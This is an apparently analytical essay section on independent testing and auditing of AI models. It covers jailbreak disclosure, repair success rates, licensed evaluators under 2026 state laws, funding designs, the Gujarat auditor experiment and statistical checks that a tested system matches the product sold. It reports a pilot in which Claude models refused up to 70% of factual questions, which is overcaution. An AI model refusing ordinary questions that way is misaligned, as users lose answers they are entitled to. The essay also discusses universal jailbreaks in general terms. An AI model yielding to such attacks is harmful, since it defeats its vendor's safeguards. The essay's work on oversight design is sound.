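The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) can install a browser on its own computer, and the Voting Village could buy a voting machine, but nobody outside the vendor can get a copy of a leading commercial model. Testers can only buy access to the vendor's servers, where the vendor sees each prompt and could block an attack before the tester has finished the report. The tester would then have trouble proving that the attack ever worked. The vendor can change a hosted model overnight, and outsiders can't compare the old and new versions as they can with patched software.

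Models with downloadable weights are the exception, which is why OpenAI's gpt-oss contest came closest to Pwn2Own. But a repair deadline does little to fix copies the vendor can no longer reach.

Repairs are also harder to define. Correcting a faulty line of code often removes the flaw completely, but an AI company usually retrains the model or adjusts a filter, which makes an attack work less often. If a repair cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 20% to 2%, the company could reasonably report a 90% improvement. An attacker who tries 100 times still has an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A stricter filter could lower the rate further, but ordinary users would get more refusals.

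Under the old Project Zero rule, this would have caused arguments over whether the vendor had met the deadline. The new rule suits AI better because the disclosure date no longer depends on a fix. Silvanovich stopped judging whether a flaw counted as fixed because her team had too many reports to argue about each one, but AI testers would need to do the same even if they had only a few reports.

Deciding what to publish on that date is harder. Project Zero has defended releasing details of unpatched flaws by arguing that they rarely help attackers much. A typical report covers one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. That argument was already weaker by November 2026, because language models were doing some of the skilled work. It hardly applies to a universal jailbreak, which a person with no skill can paste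 into a chat window. For such flaws, the report published at the deadline should give the vendor's name, the model version, the type of failure and how often the attack worked. Only the vendor and perhaps a few trusted testers should have the prompt itself.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each vulnerability report within about a week, giving the vendor, product, date and deadline but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The team believes attackers gain nothing useful from learning that a complex product has another flaw. A similar list for AI models would let readers see how many reports each company had received and how long it had left them open. This would work for flaws that independent researchers find with ordinary accounts, but to include flaws found through a company's own bounty, the company would first have to let its testers say that they had found something.

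## Proposed safeguards: licensed evaluators, separate funding and fixed terms for events

Most of the protections that security researchers have won apply to a hosted AI model only if its maker agrees. In 2026 several US legislatures tried to provide some independence by law. Many of their measures rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Legislators had audits rather than contests in mind, so the host of a testing event would still have to write most of the safeguards into the event's contracts.

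### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law requires large developers to undergo an outside audit, which the comparable California and New York laws do not. From 1 January 2028, a developer must hire an auditor every year if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

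The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, chiefly that it write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in certain kinds of incident. The auditor does not have to test any model, so a company that followed a weak plan could get a clean report.

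The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the act, neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm such as Accenture could audit a business partner such as Anthropic.

The access terms are fairly strong. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the act. But the company may require the auditor to read these materials on company premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

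Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. This would make part of METR's practice of disclosing redactions compulsory. But the company decides what to remove, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials could therefore struggle to tell whether a redaction was justified.

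Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

Two other clauses could affect testing events. When a large developer launches a model, it must disclose how far third-party evaluators helped assess the model's catastrophic risks, but need not disclose who paid them. It also may not make materially misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it advertised a clean contest result from a heavily filtered prototype as if it applied to the product on sale.

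### Voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut

California's governor approved two related laws on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for designating IVOs. No company has to hire one. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result, and it must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The law does not give IVOs a right of access to models or require them to publish their findings. Their annual reports to the state cover their methods, governance and funding instead.

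A company's main reason to hire an IVO is the chance of being sued. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have gone further by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators were probably right to drop this presumption, because it would have given companies a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

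The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with California law. Under the conflict rules listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, audit their own work, or seek a job with the company during the audit. Accountancy firms can follow their profession's rules instead. Auditors must report any material gaps in their access. But the report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it, so the public may never learn about the gaps.

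The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) created the state's pilot for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, according to the Assembly's official summary (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, explains that the state sets safety goals, the IVOs develop technical criteria, and companies volunteer their products. Companies whose products pass get evidence they can use in civil lawsuits. An earlier version of the pilot was due to begin on 1 July 2027, according to the audit firm BABL AI. A university institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to keep it. Its results may be hard to generalise, since companies that expect to fail have little reason to volunteer.

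| Law | Independence | Access | Publication | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest either way, no payment by result | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | Redacted report within 30 days | Auditor, risk plan, redactions |
| California SB 813 | No control by the company, no payment by result | No right of access | No duty to publish findings | Whether to take part, which IVO, what access |
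| California AB 1405 | No relationship that would impair independence | No right of access, but the report must describe gaps | Report goes to the company | What access, whether to publish |
| Connecticut pilot | State approves up to five IVOs | No terms in the official summary | No terms in the official summary | Whether to take part |

### The federal bills

Congress had passed neither of the two main federal proposals by early December 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. A later version, covered by the news site Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would create a regulator in the department with the power to block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards.

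The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies would no longer choose their evaluators, but the evaluators' independence from politicians would matter more. According to Transformer, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Neither proposal would override stronger state laws. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must start again, so the proposals' terms on access and publication could still change substantially.

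### Separating the payer from the tester

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues proposed a fuller design, in which companies pay for assessments but do not choose the assessor. Two of the four authors, Kalkar and Chowdhury, belong to Humane Intelligence, which runs such tests and could compete for the work. The four also proposed that IVOs assess ordinary business uses of AI as well as the leading models, which would enlarge the market for assessments. But they would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, which could cost firms like Humane Intelligence money.

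Each assessment would begin with a preregistered plan, including where evaluators have access and for how long. A company that objected to a request for information would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. Kalkar and colleagues borrow this procedure partly from the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms can object to researchers' data requests but must suggest another way to meet them.

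If the evidence still did not arrive, the IVO could report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company could not earn a pass by withholding information. This works only if regulators and customers treat that result as clearly worse than a pass. Otherwise, a company that expects to fail would have a reason to withhold evidence.

The reports would come in tiers:

- The company and the body that oversees IVOs would get the full findings, as would a regulator or court where the company had to correct something.
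- People settling a dispute would get the parts relevant to it.
- A business that uses the model would get the findings on its own use, without the developer's secrets.
- Standard-setters and policymakers would get anonymous findings combined from many assessments.
- The public would get those too, along with a statement for each assessment giving its scope, overall result and limitations.

An overseer with the full findings could check whether the public statement was fair, which Illinois officials may be unable to do with a redacted copy. The public would still have to rely on the IVO and its overseer for most of the evidence.

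Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. Its administrator would choose among the IVOs' bids, comparing prices only among those that met technical and security requirements. A company could object to the chosen IVO over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The IVO would earn its fee by completing agreed stages of the work, and would receive nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator would keep a reserve for retests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

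Compulsory fees already work this way in medicine, where US drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the FDA's review of their products. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, is funded through a separate trust, but the trust relies on Meta to refill it. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their design do not yet exist or lack the necessary powers.

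### How deeply an auditor should look

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Under their proposal, AAL-1, the best practice at the time, would be the baseline for all leading developers. The most advanced companies would soon move to AAL-2, where auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

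A public contest would not count as an audit on this scale, because its testers see no private information. METR's later work inside Anthropic, which included staff interviews and internal data, was probably a step towards AAL-2. But the levels describe how much an auditor can see and verify, not who chose the auditor or controls publication. An auditor with excellent access could still have a contract that lets the company block its report. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat independence as a separate requirement. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard contract terms, and they want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

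They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between the leading companies' releases at about two months, so a company could release about six models between Illinois audits.

### What happened when auditors in Gujarat changed paymasters

The best direct test of paying inspectors from a common fund comes from pollution control in India. Many industrial plants in Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

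The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors caught only about 12% of violators. A plant with a clean report would still have had a 56% chance of exceeding the limit, compared with 59% for all plants.

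Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement was not only due to more honest people doing the work. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the cuts coming from the highest emitters. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors.

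The experiment changed several things at once, so the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements can't be separated. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, which gave owners a strong reason to clean up once the readings were accurate, but most readers of an AI evaluation have no such power. A technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again, while AI testers may disagree about what counts as a failure.

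The effect may therefore be much larger or smaller in AI. But the experiment is much better evidence than an argument from incentives, because the same inspectors reported differently under different rules. The Illinois and California laws do not require random assignment, central payment or routine repeat checks. A contest host could adopt a cheap version of all three by drawing judges by lot from a qualified list, paying them from a fund that sponsors do not control, and having other judges rescore a random fifth of the submissions.

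### Checking that the tested system is the product

An independent auditor can still end up testing the wrong system. A contract could require the vendor to give the tested system a fixed identifier covering the model, its hidden instructions and its filters, and to log every change during the event. The vendor could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the system's files that changes if the files change. The code would reveal no trade secrets, and an auditor with inside access could later compare it with the code computed from the product on sale.

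Testers without inside access can make a rougher check through ordinary accounts. They would send the same prompts to the supplied system and the public product during the same days, without telling the vendor which accounts were theirs. In an invented example, the supplied system fails in 40 of 500 trials (8%) and the public product in 75 of 500 (15%). If both had the same true failure rate, the best estimate of it would be 115 in 1,000, or 0.115. The size of the gap in standard errors is then

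*z* = (0.15 − 0.08) / √(0.115 × 0.885 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.5

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 2,000 comparisons. The testers could reasonably conclude that the two systems behaved differently and ask the vendor to explain. The gap would not prove cheating, because someone may have set a filter wrongly, as happened with OLMo at DEF CON in 2024.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Repeats of the same prompt tend to give the same result, however. Suppose testers tried 50 prompts ten times each, with different prompts for the two systems. With a correlation of 0.3 between repeats, *z* would fall to about 1.8, and chance could plausibly explain the result. Using the same prompts on both systems removes much of this problem.

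Small differences are also easy to miss. Testers who run 500 trials on each system have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to about 13.5%. They would need about 3,200 trials on each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 10%.

Instead of dangerous prompts, testers could use harmless ones, like the plot spoilers in NIST's exercise, if the vendor's filters treat both similarly. They would still need the vendor to promise not to close their accounts. For an unreleased model, testers would have to save the prompts and run the comparison at launch. The vendor might have fixed some flaws by then, which could explain a lower failure rate in the public product, but a higher rate would need another explanation.

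### Minimum terms for access, data and publication

A host can work out the minimum access from the claim the vendor hopes to make. If testers try one kind of attack *n* times without success, and the trials are independent, they can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This limit is 5.8% after 50 attempts and 1% after 300. A vendor that wants to claim a rate below 1% should allow at least 300 attempts at each kind of attack, and enough time to make them properly. The formula does not cover attacks nobody thought of, so testers also need time to explore.

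An outside custodian, such as a university, could hold the full record of prompts, answers and scores. The vendor would immediately get the failures it needed to fix, while the custodian withheld some test questions and let approved researchers check the scoring. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, the company keeps the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

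Because the vendor could still record prompts on its own servers, the contract would also need to ban training on the held-back questions. The ban would be hard to enforce, so the host should write some new questions for each event. A store of successful attacks would attract thieves, so the custodian should delete dangerous details that nobody needs for repairs or rescoring.

The host could announce each test before it starts, as trial registration requires in medicine, and publish the results within, say, 60 days, before the model is badly out of date. If a flaw had not yet been fixed, the host would leave out the method. For a test before launch, the host should publish at least the main result by the launch date.

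The vendor could request redactions on a few listed grounds, such as a trade secret or a danger to the public. An arbiter would settle any disagreement, and the evaluator could always state whether the redacted evidence made the risk look higher or lower. The contract should let the evaluator publish if the vendor does not respond in time. These terms would have prevented much of the 2026 dispute over what evaluators may publish, because the vendor could have delayed or removed details but not blocked a conclusion.

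### Testing by rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly discussed testing each other's models. They had already done so in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) reports that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in factual accuracy tests, so they made few errors but were less useful. Anthropic published its findings on OpenAI's models at the same time.

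A rival AI company has skills and computing power that few evaluators can match. It has little commercial reason to praise a competitor, but it does have a reason to exaggerate the competitor's flaws. Two companies that test each other may also be lenient, since each knows the other will soon publish results about it. Companies would be especially reluctant to show rivals their training methods, so rival testing suits finished models better than inspections of how a company works.

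Wider disputes between companies can also affect access. Shortly before the two companies published their 2025 results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. A third party could reduce these problems by fixing the questions in advance, scoring the answers and publishing all the results together. With three or more companies, each could test a company other than the one testing it, so that no two could simply trade leniency.

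### Cost, leaks and the shortage of testers

Independent oversight costs money even before anyone tests a model. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites a state agency's estimate that running an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Companies with revenue above $500 million can afford to contribute, but a nonprofit with a $10,000 prize fund, like the one at DEF CON in 2024, cannot pay for a full audit. The nonprofit could still publish a version identifier, its terms and a results date at almost no cost.

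At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", saying the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reports. She warned that a register without standards would create distrust. Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs but accept much of this criticism. Few people are qualified to evaluate AI, and many of them move in the same professional and social circles as AI companies' staff and share the staff's views of the risks. Certificates for AI evaluators hardly exist. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore introduce requirements in stages, starting with expertise and conflicts of interest, which an overseer can already check.

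The shortage makes random assignment much less useful. Choosing at random from 50 qualified firms makes it hard for a company to win over its assessor in advance, but it would do little with only three firms if all of them also hoped for the company's private work.

Under central assignment, a company also can no longer choose an evaluator it trusts with its secrets. Kalkar and colleagues would have the overseer check each IVO's security and remove the licence of any that mishandled confidential information. Removing a licence would not undo a leak, so evaluators should see only what they need for the test. Testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, for example, does not usually require access to its training data.

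### Capture, and companies that stay away

The industry could gain too much influence over the rules. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that the Illinois bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate with AI companies' support. Their support does not prove that the law is weak, since careful companies may want careless rivals to follow the same rules. But companies also influence which risks the rules cover. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. California's SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, and the state could limit their influence by publishing each participant's proposals.

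A government can also capture the system, because an agency that licenses evaluators can favour those whose findings suit its political superiors. The unpublished US report of 2024 shows that a public host can keep results private. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a nongovernmental body could grant the licences, much as a nonprofit accredits American engineering degrees. Such a body would be less exposed to changes of government but would need funding that the industry could not cut off.

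Companies can also refuse to take part, and stricter terms may drive more of them away. Even Illinois can only compel an audit, not entry into a contest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy and require leading AI companies to carry insurance for AI-related risks. A contest host has less power, but it can publish a list of the companies it invited and use ordinary accounts to test the public products of those that declined.
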